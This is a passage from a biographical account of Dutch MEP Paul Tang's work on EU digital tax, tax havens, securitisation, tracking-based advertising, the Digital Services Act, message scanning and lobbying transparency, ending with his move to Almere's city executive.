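The minimum rate that Tang had failed to get into his report became EU law in December 2022, at 15% for groups with revenue above €750 million. It came from a worldwide agreement at the OECD, so the EPP dissenters were at least partly right that this was the better route.

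### A tax on digital revenue

Six days after the vote on the common base, the Commission proposed a stopgap digital services tax of 3% on revenue from online advertising, platforms that connect users, and the sale of data about users. It would apply to companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue, including more than €50 million from these services in the EU.

A company with €200 million of such revenue in the EU would owe €6 million, whether or not it made a profit. That would be 10% of its profit if it earned €60 million on that revenue, but 60% if it earned €10 million. Supporters accepted this crude result because revenue is much harder to move on paper than profit.

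Tang was again the rapporteur. Parliament lowered the EU threshold to €40 million and extended the tax to online content such as video and music, which would have covered streaming services. The vote in December 2018 was 451 to 69, with 64 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a database of EU legislation.

By then France and Germany had suggested narrowing the tax to advertising. In March 2019 finance ministers failed to agree even on that, with Ireland, Sweden and Denmark among the opponents, and decided to wait for the OECD. Several countries, including France, Italy and Spain, introduced their own taxes.

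In April 2019 Tang and Henk Nijboer, a PvdA member of the Dutch House of Representatives, presented a bill for a Dutch version. It did not become law.

### Naming tax havens

The Netherlands was one of the countries through which multinationals routed their profits, and Tang said so early on. *'Snij belastingparadijzen de pas af'* (Meijer, 2015) reports a television debate in which he called Dutch tax arrangements completely out of hand. He said Portugal and Greece were losing revenue because of them, and that the Netherlands should start taxing money that passed through it to places such as the Bahamas. Henk Volberda, a professor of business, replied that it was wrong to call the Netherlands a tax haven. He said that countries compete in many ways and that multinationals bring jobs and prosperity. That is a fair defence of companies with offices and factories in the country, but routing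 money through it creates very few jobs.

In December 2017 EU finance ministers adopted their first list of tax havens, which covered only countries outside the EU. Later that month Parliament voted on the recommendations of the Panama Papers inquiry. Tang had tabled an amendment to name five member states as tax havens: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands. The amendment failed in a 327–327 tie, apparently because one supporter voted against it by mistake.

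He tried again with the final report of TAX3. In an amendment collected in Parltrack's *42 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2018/2121(INI)*, he accused some member states of confiscating the tax base of others by attracting profits made elsewhere. Parliament named the five countries in March 2019. The European Parliament's *Paul Tang elected as chairperson of the new subcommittee on tax matters* calls him the driving force behind the decision.

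It had no legal effect, and the official list still covers only countries outside the EU. But in January 2021 the Netherlands began to tax interest and royalties that companies pay to related companies in low-tax countries, which is close to what Tang had proposed on television. His party was not in the government that introduced the tax, and other countries and the Commission had also been pressing the Netherlands, so his influence on it is hard to measure. In *Member of European Parliament Paul Tang*, an interview with van de Wiel (2023), he said he thought his work had made a difference in the Netherlands as well.

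### The subcommittee on tax

Parliament's earlier tax committees had all been temporary, and Tang had pushed for a permanent one. FISC had 30 members and a mandate to work on tax fraud, evasion and avoidance. Soon after he was elected chair, he promised to make it "the European hub for debate on tax issues" (Wired-Gov, *Tax committee chair*, 2020).

FISC was mainly a forum for debate. It could question commissioners, ministers and experts, and it sent delegations to Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Singapore, the United States and elsewhere. It also organised a two-day tax conference with the Commission. But FISC was a subcommittee of ECON, which still took the formal votes on legislation. Even ECON could only produce an opinion on tax law. Lídia Pereira, who coordinated the EPP's work in FISC, wrote in the European Parliament's *FISC Activity Report 2020-2024* that taxation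 was at the core of national sovereignty, although the single market demanded close cooperation.

### Securitisation

Parliament had much more power over financial regulation than over tax, and the first major legislation Tang worked on in that area concerned securitisation. A bank that securitises mortgages bundles them and sells investors the right to the repayments. It gets its money back sooner and can lend again. Before the 2008 crisis, American lenders sold on many bad loans in this way, and they had little reason to check whether borrowers could repay because investors took on the risk. EU rules had therefore required sellers to keep at least 5% of the risk since 2011.

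In September 2015 the Commission proposed to revive the securitisation market. Banks and insurers would have to hold less capital against securitisations that met standards for being "simple, transparent and standardised", and the share that sellers had to keep would stay at 5%. Tang became rapporteur that December. The Commission and the banks wanted a quick decision, but he told the commissioner responsible, Jonathan Hill, that he would not be rushed. In his draft of June 2016 he raised the share to 20%. Parliament's negotiating text, agreed in December, set it at 10% and let regulators raise it to as much as 20%. The final law of 2017 set it at 5%, as the Commission had proposed.

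Banks and their trade associations had argued that a higher share would destroy the market the law was supposed to revive. On €1 billion of mortgages, a seller would have to keep €200 million of the risk instead of €50 million, leaving much less room for new lending. They also pointed out that European securitisations had lost far less in the crisis than American ones.

The percentage was perhaps the wrong thing to fight over, because the law lets sellers choose between several ways of keeping their share. If borrowers fail to repay €30 million of the €1 billion, a bank that has kept 5% of every class of the securities loses €1.5 million, while a bank that has agreed to absorb the first losses, up to 5% of the total, loses the full €30 million. Raising the first bank's share to 20% would increase its loss to only €6 million. Requiring sellers to take the first losses would have given them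 a much stronger reason to lend carefully than Tang's higher percentage, though it would also have made it harder for them to pass on risk.

Parliament did win other safeguards in the negotiations. The law generally bans repackaging securitisations into new securitisations, a practice that had made some products before 2008 almost impossible to value. It forbids sellers to pick out loans they expect to perform worse than similar ones they keep. It also requires most public deals to report data on the underlying loans to a supervised central database. The rules have applied since January 2019. The European market stayed small for years, and in June 2025 the Commission proposed to lighten the checks and reporting. Industry groups blame the rules for the market's size, but for much of the period banks could borrow very cheaply from the European Central Bank and had less need to sell their loans.

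### Sustainable finance and other files

FIX Trading Community's *Paul Tang* also lists him as rapporteur for the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation, on which Parliament and the governments agreed in March 2019. The regulation requires fund managers, insurers and pension funds to explain how environmental and social problems could reduce the value of an investment. They must also report the harm their investments do to people and the environment, a requirement Parliament had pressed for. All but the largest firms may instead explain why they do not consider that harm.

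The regulation has applied since March 2021 but has not worked as intended. It set disclosure requirements for two kinds of "green" fund but no minimum standards for either. Fund managers used the two categories as quality labels anyway, so funds with very different investments could look equally green. In November 2025 the Commission proposed creating three categories with minimum criteria and dropping the requirement for firms to report on harm across all their investments. The 2019 rules still applied in 2026.

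Tang was also rapporteur for the European Green Bond Standard, which Parliament and the governments agreed in 2023. To use the label, an issuer must put at least 85% of the money into activities that meet the EU's taxonomy, its official list of sustainable activities, and have an approved outside reviewer check the bond. Tang wanted stricter disclosure for all bonds sold as green, but disclosure remained optional for bonds without the label. The standard has applied since December 2024 and was still voluntary in 2026.

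In his last years as an MEP, he was co-rapporteur for a directive against money laundering, adopted in 2024, which gives journalists and campaigners access to registers of who really owns companies. He also negotiated for the social democrats on the digital euro, a proposed electronic form of central bank money, but Parliament had not adopted a position on it when he left.

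## Digital policy and departure from Brussels, 2019–2024

In his second term Tang was also a substitute member of the civil liberties committee (LIBE), which deals with privacy and policing. He soon started asking the Commission about technology companies, as Parltrack's *37 Written questions of Paul TANG* shows. On 31 January 2020 he asked about adapting the "essential facility" doctrine to the digital age. Under this competition law doctrine, a company that controls something its rivals cannot do without, such as a port, may have to let them use it. He asked about TikTok a week later, and in April about schools and universities that use surveillance software without offering students an alternative.

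Tang was also a shadow rapporteur for LIBE's 2021 opinion on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the media, according to Parltrack's *7 Shadow opinions of Paul TANG*. Parliament's rapporteurs on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal.

The digital services tax had already led Tang to online advertising and the business of Google and Facebook. In *Broad support for strictly regulating tracking ads*, he wanted to stop companies from basing ads on personal data. He thought the practice harmed children and privacy, and also hurt advertisers and the media economically. He complained that big technology companies tried to get around every earlier attempt to regulate them, a complaint that would also have fitted his work on multinationals and tax.

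### Tracking-based advertising

Tang and 18 other MEPs from the social democrats, the liberals, the Greens and the Left launched the Tracking-free Ads Coalition on 28 January 2021, with support from more than 25 organisations, companies and academics. Google sent its European policy head for digital advertising to debate Tang at the launch, according to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2021).

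The coalition wanted to end advertising that depends on monitoring people. Amnesty International's *Tracking-based advertising* (2022) describes how companies follow people online and offline, build a profile of each person and show them ads that match their inferred interests or traits.

Suppose a woman reads about diabetes on one website, looks at running shoes on another and then opens a newspaper's site. Cookies, which are small files that websites store in her browser, let advertising companies recognise her on all three. They may infer that she has a health problem and wants to exercise. While the newspaper's page loads, the site puts the space beside the article up for automated auction and sends information about her to all the bidders, including those that lose. Advertisers' software bids within a fraction of a second, and the winner's ad appears. On Facebook or Instagram, a single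 company (now called Meta) does the tracking, runs the auction and shows the ad.

The alternative is contextual advertising, where the ad depends on the page's content. An article about running carries an ad for running shoes, whoever is reading it.

Privacy was only one reason for wanting a ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, pointed to Russian state operatives who had targeted people already receptive to conspiracy theories with messages casting doubt on elections. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought tracking made fraud and identity theft more likely.

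Tang wanted both better enforcement of EU privacy law and a general ban on surveillance-based advertising. The law already required companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. *Time to ban surveillance-based advertising* (2021), a report by the Norwegian Consumer Council, argues that enforcement is slow and usually comes after the damage is done, while a general ban would force the whole industry to change.

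Advertisers and platforms replied that advertising pays for content that people would otherwise have to buy. The European Commission accepted part of this in *Initiative for a voluntary business pledge to simplify the management by consumers* (2023), where it thought people still wanted free content and relevant ads, but with more respect for their privacy. The law firm Clifford Chance argued in *The future of ads regulation in the EU* (2025) that existing laws already protected people well and that more laws could hinder innovation and investment.

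Small businesses worried more specifically about reaching customers for niche products. A shop that sells only left-handed guitars can't afford to advertise to everyone, and few websites are about left-handed guitars. Tracking lets the shop pay to reach the few people who might buy one. Contextual ads on guitar websites would reach some of them, but most of the audience would be right-handed.

The cost of a ban to publishers is harder to estimate. One speaker at the coalition's launch came from Ster, which sells advertising for the Dutch public broadcaster NPO. Ster had stopped using tracking in 2020, and its online advertising revenue rose. This is encouraging, but NPO has well-known programmes and websites on which Ster could sell space directly to advertisers. A small site with an unknown audience might do worse. But a site that is the only one to give up tracking may lose advertisers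 to competitors that keep it, and a ban for everyone would remove that problem.

Tang's website presented the plan as a blow to Google, Facebook and Amazon, though it would probably have hurt Facebook more than Google. Someone who types "running shoes" into a search engine has revealed what she wants, so Google can sell an ad for them without knowing anything else about her.

### The Digital Services Act

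The coalition's main opportunity was the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules for how online services deal with illegal content, advertising and risks to the public. The Commission had proposed it in December 2020, and it went through the ordinary legislative procedure.

The rapporteur was Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, not Tang, as the European Parliament's *Internal Market Committee endorses agreement on Digital Services Act* confirms. Several other committees wrote opinions for her committee. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member and another founder of the coalition, explains in *Digital Services Act DSA (Archive)* that he was responsible for the opinion of the civil liberties committee (LIBE). Parltrack lists Tang as a shadow rapporteur for seven opinions. None is on the DSA, but they include the economic committee's opinion on its sister law, the Digital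 Markets Act.

He worked on the DSA mainly through amendments. Parltrack's *99 Amendments of Paul TANG related to 2020/0361(COD)* covers the LIBE, ECON and internal market committees. MEPs often sign amendments together, so he did not necessarily write all 99. Some went well beyond advertising. One would have stopped platforms from citing trade secrets to withhold information from their auditors. Another would have stopped platforms from combining a person's data across devices to choose which posts that person sees.

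An amendment in the internal market committee contained the coalition's central demand. The table compares it with the law.

| | Amendment | DSA as adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | Only contextual ads, based on information such as keywords | Ads based on profiling allowed, unless the profiling uses sensitive data such as health, religion or sexual orientation |
| Minors | The same | No ads based on profiling if the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor |
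| Who must comply | Online services in general | Online platforms, except small companies |

The last row matters because the DSA's advertising limits apply only to platforms, which are services such as social networks or marketplaces that store and publish what their users supply. A newspaper's website normally isn't a platform, so only general privacy law applies to the auction in the earlier example. On Facebook, Meta could still show the woman ads for running shoes because she had looked at them, but it could not use a profile of her health to choose ads.

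Parliament had asked for more than this, though less than a full ban. Before the January 2022 vote, Amnesty International urged MEPs to strengthen the committee's text. Parliament then adopted a position that would have made refusing tracking as easy as accepting it and given people who refused another way to use the service. The Markup's *Is Momentum Shifting Toward a Ban on Behavioral Advertising* (2022) credits the coalition with many of the stricter limits. Breyer was pleased and expected the vast majority of people to refuse tracking. People vs Big Tech, a network of campaign groups, welcomed the vote but regretted that Parliament had missed the chance of a full ban.

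The negotiations with governments removed the rule on refusing but kept the limits on sensitive data and minors. Fortune (2022) reported after the January vote that the advertising trade body IAB Europe had wanted more clarity on how a ban for minors would work. The final law doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra data to find out how old someone is. This avoids more surveillance, but a 15-year-old who passes for an adult may still get ads based on her profile.

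The Digital Markets Act filled part of the gap by requiring the largest technology companies to get users' consent before combining their personal data from different services.

Tracking-based advertising therefore continued. In November 2023 ICCL published two reports indicating that foreign countries were exploiting the data auctions. On Tang's initiative, MEPs from three groups then asked the Commission what it would do to protect political decision-makers, according to Agence Europe's *Targeted advertising, MEPs question Commission on possible measures to protect data*.

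### Political advertising

In November 2021 the Commission proposed separate rules for political advertising. Sandro Gozi, an Italian who sat for a French party in the liberal group, led Parliament's work on the proposal as rapporteur. Parltrack lists Tang as a shadow rapporteur for the LIBE committee's opinion, which the Hungarian liberal Anna Júlia Donáth drafted.

Parliament approved the final text in February 2024 by 470 votes to 50, with 105 abstentions. An online platform may use personal data to target someone with a political ad only if it collected the data from that person and has their explicit consent for this particular use. It may not use profiles based on sensitive data, or any data about minors. Each ad must carry a notice stating who paid for it and how much. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads unless they are permanent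 residents who can vote in that election.

The rules on political ads are closer to the coalition's aim than the DSA is, because a platform needs a person's separate agreement to profile them for these ads, and few people are likely to give it. Under the DSA, platforms can still profile adults for commercial ads using most of what they do online.

Most of the rules took effect on 10 October 2025. By then the two largest sellers of online advertising had announced that they would stop carrying political ads in the EU, Google in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025. Both called the new rules unworkable. Meta also dropped ads on social issues, which affected charities and campaign groups as well as parties.

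The companies had some grounds for complaint. The law covers messages that could influence an election or legislation, and a charity's ad about clean air might do either. *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (2026), a study for the European Parliament, finds that the broad definition creates legal uncertainty and may encourage large platforms to avoid risk. But the companies chose to stop running political ads altogether, when they could have labelled them and run them without targeting.

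Google and Meta's withdrawal from political advertising prevents manipulation through paid ads on their platforms better than the rules would have, but its benefit to elections is less clear. A new party with few followers can no longer buy attention there to compete with well-known politicians, whose unpaid posts can still reach millions. The law covers only paid messages, and the platforms still use personal data to decide which unpaid posts to show people.

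### Scanning private messages

In May 2022 the Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online. It would let authorities order a messaging service to search its users' messages for known and new images of abuse and for adults grooming children. Javier Zarzalejos, a Spanish member of the EPP, became LIBE's rapporteur, and Tang was the shadow rapporteur for the social democrats.

Finding known images is relatively easy, because software can compare a digital fingerprint of each file with a list. New images and grooming have no fingerprint on the list, so the software has to classify the content itself, and it makes more mistakes. If a service carries a billion messages a day and the software wrongly flags one in ten thousand, it will flag 100,000 innocent messages every day. Someone then has to look at private photographs and conversations to find the errors.

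Only the sender and the recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the service would have to scan it on the user's phone before sending it. Critics said that this would defeat the purpose of encryption, and that governments or hackers could later use the same system to look for other things. The lawyers who advise the national governments in the Council also warned that general scanning would probably violate the right to privacy.

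The Commission and many child protection groups replied that scanning already led police to victims and offenders. Some companies did it voluntarily under a temporary exemption from privacy law, but they could stop at any time, and more of them were introducing encryption. Supporters of scanning argued that children have a right to privacy too, which an abuser violates every time he shares a picture of them.

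Tang opposed general scanning of private messages. In November 2023 LIBE adopted a compromise by 51 votes to 2, with one abstention, and it became Parliament's position. A judge could order a service to scan only the messages of reasonably suspected people or groups, for a limited time. Encrypted messages would be exempt. Nearly every political group supported the compromise, so Tang shares the credit with Zarzalejos and the other negotiators, including Breyer, Parliament's best-known opponent of scanning.

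The compromise addresses the objection about mass surveillance by requiring suspicion before a scan. But it will miss some abusers, because police often have no reason to suspect them until a scan finds something. Parliament hoped to make up for this with other measures, such as safer default settings for children and a new EU centre that would search public websites for abuse material.

Governments argued about the proposal until November 2025, when they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning that would make the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. This brought them much closer to Parliament on the point Tang had cared about most, although voluntary scanning can still cover people who are not under suspicion. Negotiations between the governments and Parliament continued into 2026.

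### The lobbying complaint

Technology companies lobbied hard on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and Tang came to believe that some were hiding their lobbying. On 13 October 2022 he, Schaldemose and the German social democrat René Repasi complained to the EU Transparency Register, in which lobbyists must state whom they represent and what they spend.

Lomas (2022), in *Big Tech and industry lobby groups accused in EU transparency complaints*, counted nine complaints, two of them about Google. The others concerned Meta, Amazon and five organisations:

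- the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and IAB Europe, two trade associations;
- Allied for Startups, SME Connect and the Connected Commerce Council, whose names suggest that they speak for young or small companies.

The three MEPs alleged that the technology companies had used such groups to make their wishes look like those of small businesses, a practice known as astroturfing. One example was the Coalition for Digital Ads of SMEs, which defended tracking-based advertising and was not itself in the register. The MEPs wanted Parliament to stop admitting the companies' lobbyists if the complaints were upheld.

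Google and Amazon denied breaking the rules, and Meta had not replied when Lomas published her report. Google said it had openly declared its partnership with the Connected Commerce Council. Amazon said it worked with the council only in the United States. CCIA said it had merely signed some joint statements with one of the campaigns. IAB Europe called it absurd to suggest that it pretended to represent anyone but its own members. SME Connect said the advertising coalition consisted of 14 organisations and had always been open about belonging to SME Connect.

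Google's answer and Tang's complaint can both be right. Tang complained that an MEP who received a message from the Connected Commerce Council and looked it up would find no connection to anyone. The council's entry listed no members, so the MEP would have had to think of checking Google's entry. But the council said the register's staff had already examined its entry that spring and found it accurate. This suggests the rules were at least as much of a problem as any breach of them. A small business's argument for tracking may also be a good one even if it suits Google.

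The EU Transparency Register did not publish a decision on the nine complaints, but its annual figures show roughly how they ended. The *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* counts 55 admissible complaints from that year, of which 11 were still open in December. According to the *Annual report on the operations of the Transparency Register 2023*, staff closed ten older cases after the organisations had updated their entries or given a satisfactory explanation. One further investigation ended with an organisation's removal from the register. Staff imposed no sanctions in either year. The complaints evidently did not lead to the penalty the MEPs wanted, though they may have led some of the eight organisations to correct their entries.

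The register was poorly equipped for this kind of case, with ten full-time employees for more than 12,000 organisations. Its staff told the European Ombudsman (2023) that they could not force anyone to hand over documents, although refusing to cooperate could lead to removal. The Ombudsman was investigating how they had handled two unrelated complaints, and in February 2024 found maladministration. That same month Parliament withdrew the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists, but this was because the company had declined to attend hearings about working conditions in its warehouses.

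Tang also supported LobbyLeaks, an encrypted website where people could confidentially report lobbying by technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* (2023) lists him among the site's backers. SME Connect remained active and, according to Transparency International EU's *MEP-led lobby organisations*, declares Meta, Google and Amazon as members.

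### From Brussels to Almere

Tang announced early that he would not seek a third term, and did not stand in the European election of June 2024. On 30 May 2024 he became an alderman in Almere, a city of more than 200,000 people. Dutch aldermen run a city together with its mayor. Tang was also first deputy mayor, and was responsible for housing, spatial development and sport.

Sources differ on when he ceased to be an MEP. Parlement.com, a Dutch reference site on politics, gives 30 May, the day he took office in Almere. The European Parliament gives 15 July, the last day of the parliamentary term. The formal date is probably 15 July, because Parliament keeps the official record of its membership and would normally have recorded an earlier resignation. The difference matters little in practice, because Parliament's last plenary session before the election was in April.

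Tang stayed on in the city executive formed in July 2026. The Municipality of Almere lists him as a member for PRO, responsible for housing and spatial development.
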